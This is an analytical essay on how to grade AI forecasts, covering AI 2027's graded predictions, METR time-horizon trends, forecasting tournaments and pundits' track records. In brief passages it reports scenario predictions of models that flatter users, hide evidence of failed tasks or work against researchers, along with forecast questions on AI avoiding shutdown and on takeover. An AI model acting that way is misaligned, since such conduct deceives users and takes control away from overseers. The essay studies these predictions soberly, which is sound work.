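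Forecasters often leave it to others to list the intermediate predictions their forecasts imply. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research worked out what would have to happen in the meantime for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to come true. It gave the prediction about a 6% chance and wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions of its own.

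Deciding how much the grades should count is harder. Suppose a forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2029 gives an 80% chance that AI will pass some coding test by June, and a rival who expects it in 2060 gives 40%. A pass is twice as likely on the first view, so it would favour that view by a likelihood ratio of 2. If both had said 80%, a pass would not help to choose between them, however impressive the prediction looked. Even a high ratio supports only the part of the view that produced the prediction, because someone can be good at forecasting coding tests and still be a poor judge of whether AI will turn against people.

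### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to test because Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many dated figures. The AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario, graded its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. For each figure, the group estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario allows ten months for an advance that actually takes twenty, the pace is 50%.

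Overall, they put the pace at about 65%. They averaged over categories of prediction because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

| What *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
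| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| A lead of three to nine months for the top company | Two months at most |
| AI agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice | Broadly correct |
| No more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | One possible exception, when xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" |

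The scenario's clearest miss was on the coding test. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the models made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. This is weak evidence against the scenario's view in particular, because nearly everybody overestimated progress on the test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which forecasters expected a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue.

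Some of the correct predictions were also easy. Kokotajlo's team admits that its description of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when the scenario was published. A more serious weakness is that a scenario graded by its pace can hardly fail. If events move at 65% of the predicted speed, the team concludes that the story is right but will unfold later than predicted. The team says events might instead take a different direction, but it did not specify in advance what would count as one.

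At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of over the course of 2027. Stretching the whole race ending by the same factor would move human extinction from mid-2030 to about the spring of 2033, well after Huang's deadline. But the last part might not stretch by the same factor, because it depends on how fast robots can build factories, which the 2025 grades don't measure.

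### Dates that moved out and back

The authors have changed their forecasts several times since publication. Most of the changes concern the "Automated Coder", the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" is the later point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

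| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Explosive progress (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

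In December, the AI Futures Project pushed its dates later because its new model of AI progress, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. The new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of the change. New AI systems had done better than the team expected on long coding tasks, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the ability he thought an Automated Coder would need. He now required it to reliably do coding tasks lasting one year instead of three.

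In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from which questions they counted, because they had dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the poor one about SWE-bench. They also recorded new misses. The scenario had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would be secure against organised criminals and insiders. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, though that has no direct bearing on how fast the technology moves.

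The November change was much bigger. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

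Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability under 4% to an acceleration that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast receives a logarithmic penalty of at least 3.2, slightly worse than the penalty for a 95% forecast of doom by 2030 that proves wrong. The forecasters openly discuss why their model failed. Still, their median date moved out by more than a year and came back within twelve months, so it was never very firm, and the 2027 date deserves the same caution.

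Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence behind the change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, later put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

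The new forecast would be hard to judge in any case. No company is likely to face a choice between firing all its researchers and giving up AI, so somebody would have to guess which it would prefer. Since August the authors have also made their forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the new forecast is void if Amodei gets the slower pace he asked for.

### The length of tasks that AI can do

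METR also publishes the trend that many of these forecasts rely on. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in its original data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

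That is very fast, but it is slower than *AI 2027* requires. In a central version of the scenario's timetable, AI can complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, and can do so 80% of the time instead of half. Going from 27 hours to 120 takes just over two doublings, so on this measure progress is at least six months behind the scenario. One of METR's two November results therefore puts progress ahead of the scenario, and the other puts it behind. The two results measure different things, and a company's unreleased models may be well ahead of its public ones, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either result alone.

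Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and had estimated the rest. Short-term impressions are unreliable too. In March, Cotra decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year had been far too low, but that forecast is close to METR's November figure.

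Tasks with checkable answers may also make the models look more capable than they are. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The central estimate for OpenAI was an 80% success rate on tasks of about 12 minutes, and the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of both and that some of the tasks might have been impossible. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace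 a researcher for three days.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A few people who mostly agree with one another wrote the scenario. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, began the largest comparison of people who disagree. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, who answered 172 questions about threats to humanity from June to October. They first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The Institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading others.

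They persuaded hardly anyone. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. When all causes were included, experts put extinction at 6% and catastrophe at 20%, while superforecasters put them at 1% and 9%. Both groups put the risks from AI by 2030 well below 1%.

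By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the level of progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
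| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all, so the real figure is much lower, though it still favours the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order in forecasts covering the next 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

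However, the experts' success with AI may come partly from a general habit of expecting technology to move quickly. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was too high by a factor of 60, about twice the superforecasters' error. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both beat members of the public by a wide margin, but the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

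The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk, which is the most important result for doom forecasts. So neither worried forecasters nor sceptics can cite the most accurate participants for support. The result does not show that accuracy is irrelevant, because only a few of the questions were about AI and many were about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions do little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. The next batch comes due in 2030. It includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

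### Looking for events that would change minds

If the questions that happen to come due are uninformative, researchers can look for better ones. The Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people, as Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups searched together for events by 2030 that would most change their estimates.

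One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap, or 5%.

An invented example helps explain why the shift is so small. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks a warning sign is 40% likely to appear by 2030. Her estimate of the risk will rise from 20% to 26% if it appears and fall to 16% if it doesn't. Weighted by their likelihood, these must average 20%, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate, she should raise it now. A sceptic thinks the sign is 10% likely and would move from 0.12% to 1% if it appeared, or to 0.02% if it didn't. The gap between them starts at about 20 points, and would grow to 25 if the sign appeared or shrink to 16 if it didn't. If the sign has a 25%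 chance of appearing, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is about 18 points.

Although the two would still be far apart in percentage points, the sceptic in this example would put the risk eight times as high as before, which might well change the policies he supports.

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions about once a month. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in the ninth round, the panel thought a catastrophe related to AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The first figure rounds to Huang's 0%. Hubinger's minimum for extinction alone implies a chance of about 1.2% to 4.4% by the end of 2030 under the patterns of risk worked out earlier, which is at least four times the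 panel's figure for a catastrophe.

The same publication introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones, such as conditional forecasts. It is similarly unclear whether a human forecaster with an excellent record on elections would do well on unusual questions.

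### Scoring by agreement

Some questions will never have an answer that anyone can use, including whether AI will kill everybody by 2100. In 2021, Karger and three colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute for checking such forecasts against the outcome, and the tournament used a version of it for distant dates. A forecaster predicts the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and the organisers pay her according to how close she comes. They can pay at once, without waiting for an outcome that would leave nobody alive to penalise a mistaken forecast of 0%.

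Skilled people with the same evidence should end up near the truth, so forecasters rewarded for predicting those people's answer should do best by working out the truth themselves. In tests on questions that did come due, forecasters with this incentive were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring works badly when the skilled group shares a mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. She scores best by answering 0.4%, and the organisers never learn what she thinks. The tournament's results showed that superforecasters as a group had expected AI to progress far too slowly. If a forecaster in 2022 had foreseen the Olympiad gold medal, she would have scored best under this method by giving the answer she expected from the group. Reciprocal scoring can encourage careful work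 on a question, but it cannot show whether the group is right.

### From capability to danger

Most interim predictions so far are about what AI can do. For a forecast of extinction to come true, AI must also escape control and then kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until AI reaches some ability, the time until people can no longer change course, and the time until everyone is dead. He thinks it is realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. He also reports that Christiano, who gave no date in September, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

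A good record of forecasting AI capability can do little to settle disagreements about extinction risk. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic both thought superintelligence by 2029 was 20% likely, and fast progress leads both to raise this to 60%. The worried forecaster thinks such a machine would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, so her estimate of extinction risk rises from 10% to 30%. The sceptic puts that chance at 0.1%, so his estimate rises from 0.02% to 0.06%. Both estimates have tripled, and hers is still 500 times his. The participants in the Institute's 2023 study were in roughly this position. Both groups thought it close to 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most intellectual work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

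Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but their low estimates of extinction could still be right if people are good at controlling machines or hard to wipe out. How much sceptics should change their view depends on their reasons for it. AI's progress since 2022 has greatly weakened the argument that the risk is low because powerful AI is decades away. It barely weakens Marcus's argument about the missing route to killing everyone, because he already assumes that superintelligence will come.

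Tests of the danger itself have to cover how AI systems behave and whether people can correct them. *AI 2027* makes a few predictions of this kind. The model it describes for 2025 flatters its users and, in staged tests, hides evidence that it has failed at a task. Its authors graded such passages only by general impression, and many sceptics would have expected the same faults. The scenario's more distinctive prediction is that in autumn 2027 researchers will find evidence that their most advanced system is working against them. LeCun's view implies fewer break-ins by then, provided companies have fixed their sandboxes.

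## Individual track records and the explanations given for missed dates

Amodei, Yudkowsky, Huang and LeCun all made predictions about technology well before September 2026, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed. Their records matter because much of the dispute depends on whose judgement to trust. But anyone who has talked about the future for twenty years has said both foolish and prescient things, so critics and admirers can choose which to quote.

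### Choosing the predictions before grading them

A fair grader decides how to select predictions before looking up any outcomes. She might take a set list of interviews, essays and talks, pull out every statement that names an outcome and a date, and grade those whose date has passed. She counts hits as well as misses, lists the predictions still open, and applies the same rule to the forecaster's opponents.

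Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, compiled a well-known list of Yudkowsky's misses without such a rule, and called his own examples "cherry-picked". He later explained that he had used the first cases that came to mind and had not wanted to spend time on a full accounting, which might have turned up more successes. His list shows that Yudkowsky has made bad predictions, but not how often he has made them.

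Counting only misses also rewards people for making no predictions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because people with clean records have mostly made no big claims. A grader can allow for this by comparing each prediction with what a rival said at the time.

Undated claims need separate treatment. Nobody can refute "AI will do this someday" by waiting. A sceptic's claim that "AI will never do this" can't be confirmed either, but a grader can mark it wrong once there is a single counterexample.

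### Yudkowsky's early deadlines

In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it could destroy the planet and was almost certain to be deliberately misused. The technology he described did not arrive, and people could check this part of his forecast because the arrival would have come before any catastrophe. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but that prediction also failed.

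Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers having a deep insight and building, with little computing power, an AI that could rewrite itself and soon take over. He gave no date, so no deadline has passed, but the prediction looks poor now that progress depends on enormous data centres. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky thought economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. The exact words, in Garfinkel's footnote, are milder. Hanson had raised the number, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except at the very end of the process. Hanson also judged badly when he praised Cyc, a project to write out common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end.

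Yudkowsky's record also includes successes. He took the prospect of human-level AI seriously when few others did. In 2022 he gave AI a more than 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it less than 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.

Ngo and Garfinkel disagree about what such a record means. Ngo thinks readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his general view very seriously, because he found important ideas before almost anyone else. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky is unusually original but sees no reason to give his probabilities extra weight. The exact probability can matter a great deal. Another commenter pointed out that someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should value work on preventing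 extinction from pandemics at a ten-thousandth of its normal worth, whereas someone who is 50% sure should value it at half.

Garfinkel is more convincing about probabilities. Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his present one about AI, since in both he considers a new technology almost certain to be fatal. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's accounts of those early mistakes are about how long he took to see the danger of AI, not his habit of overconfident forecasting. This record is a good reason to discount his near certainty, though his arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

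### Amodei on who writes the code

Amodei's most quoted prediction is much easier to date. On 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026, though he did not say whose code he meant.

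After the first deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied the prediction to Anthropic alone, the most generous reading, and still found it wrong in October. The paper estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and the whole company might have been close to that share if single-use scripts were counted.

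Fortune (2026) reported that by late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". If he and Redwood Research were both right, Anthropic passed 90% between one and five months late. Cherny's figure needs some caution, because Redwood Research judged another employee's autumn claim of 90% to be false. Fortune also reported that the share in most other businesses was still only 20% to 40% in January.

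A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged it more generously. The post was planned as a chance to laugh at the prediction, but it concluded that AI may well be writing more than 90% of all new lines of code, partly because people now use it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. The prediction can therefore be roughly true of lines of code without implying that AI has taken over 90% of programmers' work. Amodei had not said it would, and in the same answer he explained that people would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

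Redwood Research inferred from "three to six months" that Amodei saw about a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six months. On that reading, his logarithmic penalty for the miss is a modest 1.05 or so (−ln 0.35). Redwood Research was more concerned that he did not admit the miss. In October he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he clarified only when pressed that he meant many teams, not all of them.

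Amodei also got one of the field's most important forecasts right. Around 2019, he was among the first to recognise that models would keep improving with more data and computing power. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a good record over a decade, but an error of a year or two would be longer than the whole period covered by his warning about the internet.

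### Huang and LeCun on what AI can do

Huang has expected AI's abilities to improve quickly. In November 2023 he said that if human-level AI means a computer that does about as well as people on tests, it would arrive within five years. That sets a deadline of November 2028. AI has already won the mathematics gold medal, so he looks more likely to have set the date too late than too early. His confidence about 2030 therefore cannot rest on a belief that AI will stay weak.

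In March 2026 Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang on his podcast how long it would be before an AI could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered that this kind of human-level AI was already here, though he said the company might not last. His answer was a generous description of what AI could do at the time. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent, which suggests that "0%" is his usual way of saying that something is not worth discussing.

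Jensen Huang's January 2026 forecast that "God AI" is very far off cannot be graded. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that he did not expect it "next week", and any date between then and his "galactic" timescale would fit what he said.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang says he reasons about a future until it is so convincing that "there's no way it won't happen". This worked when Nvidia added CUDA, software that lets graphics chips do general computing, to its gaming products. The cost consumed the company's gross profit and its market value fell to about $1.5 billion, but the decision paid off after a decade. Chief executives who were equally certain but wrong have mostly lost their companies and are rarely interviewed about it. Such certainty may help a founder persist, but it makes Huang's "0%" less informative.

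LeCun has repeatedly underestimated language models. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model became. OpenAI's text-trained models were answering such questions correctly by the end of that year.

LeCun also argued that long answers must go wrong. If each word-sized piece of text has a chance *e* of being an error that ruins the answer, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Even at one such error per thousand pieces, an answer of 10,000 pieces would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so they must either make far fewer fatal errors or correct many of them. LeCun could reply that systems which check their own work are no longer the plain language models he was criticising,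 but he would need to say in advance which systems his argument covers.

He was right about a larger prediction he made in 2016, that machines would learn mostly by predicting parts of their data, without people labelling it. Language models get most of their knowledge this way.

| Prediction | Due | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology, with catastrophic misuse to follow | 2010 | Wrong |
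| Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI surpasses humans | 2020 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2022: more than a 16% chance of an AI mathematics gold medal | 2025 | It happened; better than Christiano's forecast |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong; probably true of Anthropic a few months later |
| Amodei, 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | About right for Anthropic, wrong for most businesses; no probability to score |
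| Amodei, 2025: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70% or 80% confident) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| Huang, 2023: AI does about as well as people on tests | November 2028 | Open, and going well |
| Huang, January 2026: "God AI" is very far off | None | Cannot be graded |
| LeCun, 2022: text alone never teaches that objects move with a table | None | Wrong within a year |
| LeCun, 2025: within five years, nobody sensible builds AI mainly on language models | January 2030 | Open; leading companies still do |

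In these examples, the people warning about AI tend to predict events too early, while LeCun predicts them too late. Only the first row involves a threat to humanity's survival, so the table is a poor guide to how well any of these men can judge the chance of extinction.

### What people say when the date passes

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared political experts' forecasts with events and listed the ways they defended their failures. CXO Advisory lists three of them as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock described experts who had been wrong about Iraq but said they had made the right mistake. Earlier, he had watched advisers on the left and the right rationalise their errors about the Soviet Union so that they couldn't learn from any outcome.

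Such explanations are sometimes true, but people can nearly always find one after a missed date. A forecaster who wants to use one should therefore say beforehand what evidence would support it.

"The timing was off" is a fair explanation if the predicted steps happened in the predicted order, only later. Amodei can say this about Anthropic's code, but Yudkowsky cannot say it about nanotechnology sixteen years after his deadline. A judge can prepare for this excuse by asking for probabilities at several dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance by 2028, 70% by 2030 and 85% by 2035. If it happens in 2031, it is somewhat late but well within what she expected. If it has not happened by the end of 2035, her forecast did poorly by her own figures, and a new date should not erase the old score. *AI 2027* has revised its dates in both directions, and a judge should keep every version.

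A forecaster who says that a missed prediction nearly came true needs an independent record of how close it came. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Someone who had forecast a high risk of nuclear war that decade could fairly cite this incident. For Amodei's warning, the judges could agree now to count it as a near miss if a swarm holds a quarter of the test network for 30 days, instead of the required half. The warning would still have failed, but the failure should count against him less, and anyone who had called the danger negligible should get less credit.

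Conditions are legitimate when the forecaster states them at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares did this by limiting their forecast to superintelligence built with present methods. The judge should also ask how likely the condition is, because a forecast that is void 95% of the time has little chance of being proved wrong. As evidence, the judge should require a named event, such as a law coming into force by a certain day.

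A forecaster can fairly blame bad luck for a miss only if he gave the event some chance of happening. A sceptic who gave a catastrophe a 2% chance could point out that, of the many other events he had rated at 2%, about one in fifty had happened. Huang could not use this defence if he meant exactly 0%.

Calling a forecast "the right mistake" is an argument about how to act. Evacuating a town for a flood that never comes may be sensible, but it doesn't make the flood forecast accurate. Forecasters who might use this defence should publish in advance both the probability they believe and the probability at which they would want people to act. Hinton comes close to this when he says he wants to convey how serious the danger is, not to make a prediction.

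### When a warning prevents the disaster

The experts Tetlock studied mostly forecast events they could not influence. People who warn about AI hope to change what happens, so if 2030 passes without a catastrophe, some of them will say their warnings worked.

The usual example is the Year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented a disaster, while others thought there had never been much danger.

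A quiet New Year's Day could not settle this, because both sides expected one after the repairs. Unrepaired systems provided better evidence. In the 1990s, the tills at a Michigan grocery shop crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. In England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault was therefore real, and repairs prevented at least some harm. But countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less and also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on computers or benefited from repairs made elsewhere, but their experience suggests that some of the repair money was wasted and that the most frightening forecasts overstated the danger.

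The same approach can work for AI if the forecaster gives two probabilities in advance, one with a named safeguard and one without it. Suppose she puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% without outside evaluators and 2% with them. If companies admit the evaluators and no catastrophe occurs, that outcome is only about 1.09 times as likely under her claim that they reduced the risk as under the view that they made no difference (0.98 / 0.9). She needs other evidence, such as attacks that succeeded in sealed tests before the safeguard and failed afterwards, or worse incidents at companies that refused it.

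No such comparison is possible for extinction, because we can't observe what would have happened if nobody had acted. If tests show that the danger was real and that people responded to her warning, a forecaster can claim some credit for a safer world, but she can't claim that everybody would otherwise have died.

Huang told Rogan that attention makes new technologies safer. If he was right, the people he calls irresponsible would deserve some credit for a safe 2030.

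### The comparison with failed prophecy

Critics often compare AI warnings with religious predictions of the end of the world. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, strongly influenced popular ideas about how believers react when such predictions fail. It describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When nothing happened, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, her followers then believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts, which they had previously avoided.

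The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Someone who has given up a great deal for a belief may find it easier to persuade others of it than to abandon it.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened files from Festinger's papers to argue that the original study's central story is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. It had sent letters to magazines, planned a book and lectured teenagers who came to the house. After the date passed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

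The researchers had also changed what they were supposed to observe. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry, and he accepted the role. On the night the saucers failed to come, he openly doubted Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over his beliefs, followed him and told him, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and declared that his faith had returned. Martin then wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

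The psychologists had no fixed rule for grading either. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists treated this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December she spent about an hour and a half with a visiting airman, and they cited this as an example of how hard the group was trying to win converts.

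Later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses mostly found that failed predictions weakened conviction or recruitment. Kelly adds that reviews claiming such groups usually survive are biased because surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones. His evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. This evidence does not refute cognitive dissonance in general, which psychologists have also tested in many laboratory experiments.

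The analogy with AI is weakest for forecasts that give moderate probabilities. Martin was certain that a flood would come on a particular date, so she was proved wrong when it didn't. Hubinger gave only a moderate probability, so he would have nothing to explain away if 2030 passed without a catastrophe. Outsiders can also check many of the arguments about AI, but they could not check the messages Martin said she received from aliens.

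The comparison fits better if someone is nearly certain about one date after another. A person who gives a 95% chance of extinction by 2030, and then 95% by 2035 once the first deadline has passed, will have been wrong twice if extinction hasn't happened by 2035. If both forecasts had been sound, the chance of two misses would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. None of the people in the September dispute has forecast extinction that way.

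If Festinger's theory is right, having given up his Anthropic shares might make it harder for Coxon to change his mind. Kelly's findings make this less of a worry, because some of Martin's followers had also given up a great deal and the group still fell apart. A judge could test this by asking Coxon and Huang to write down now what they would have to see by 2030 to change their minds.
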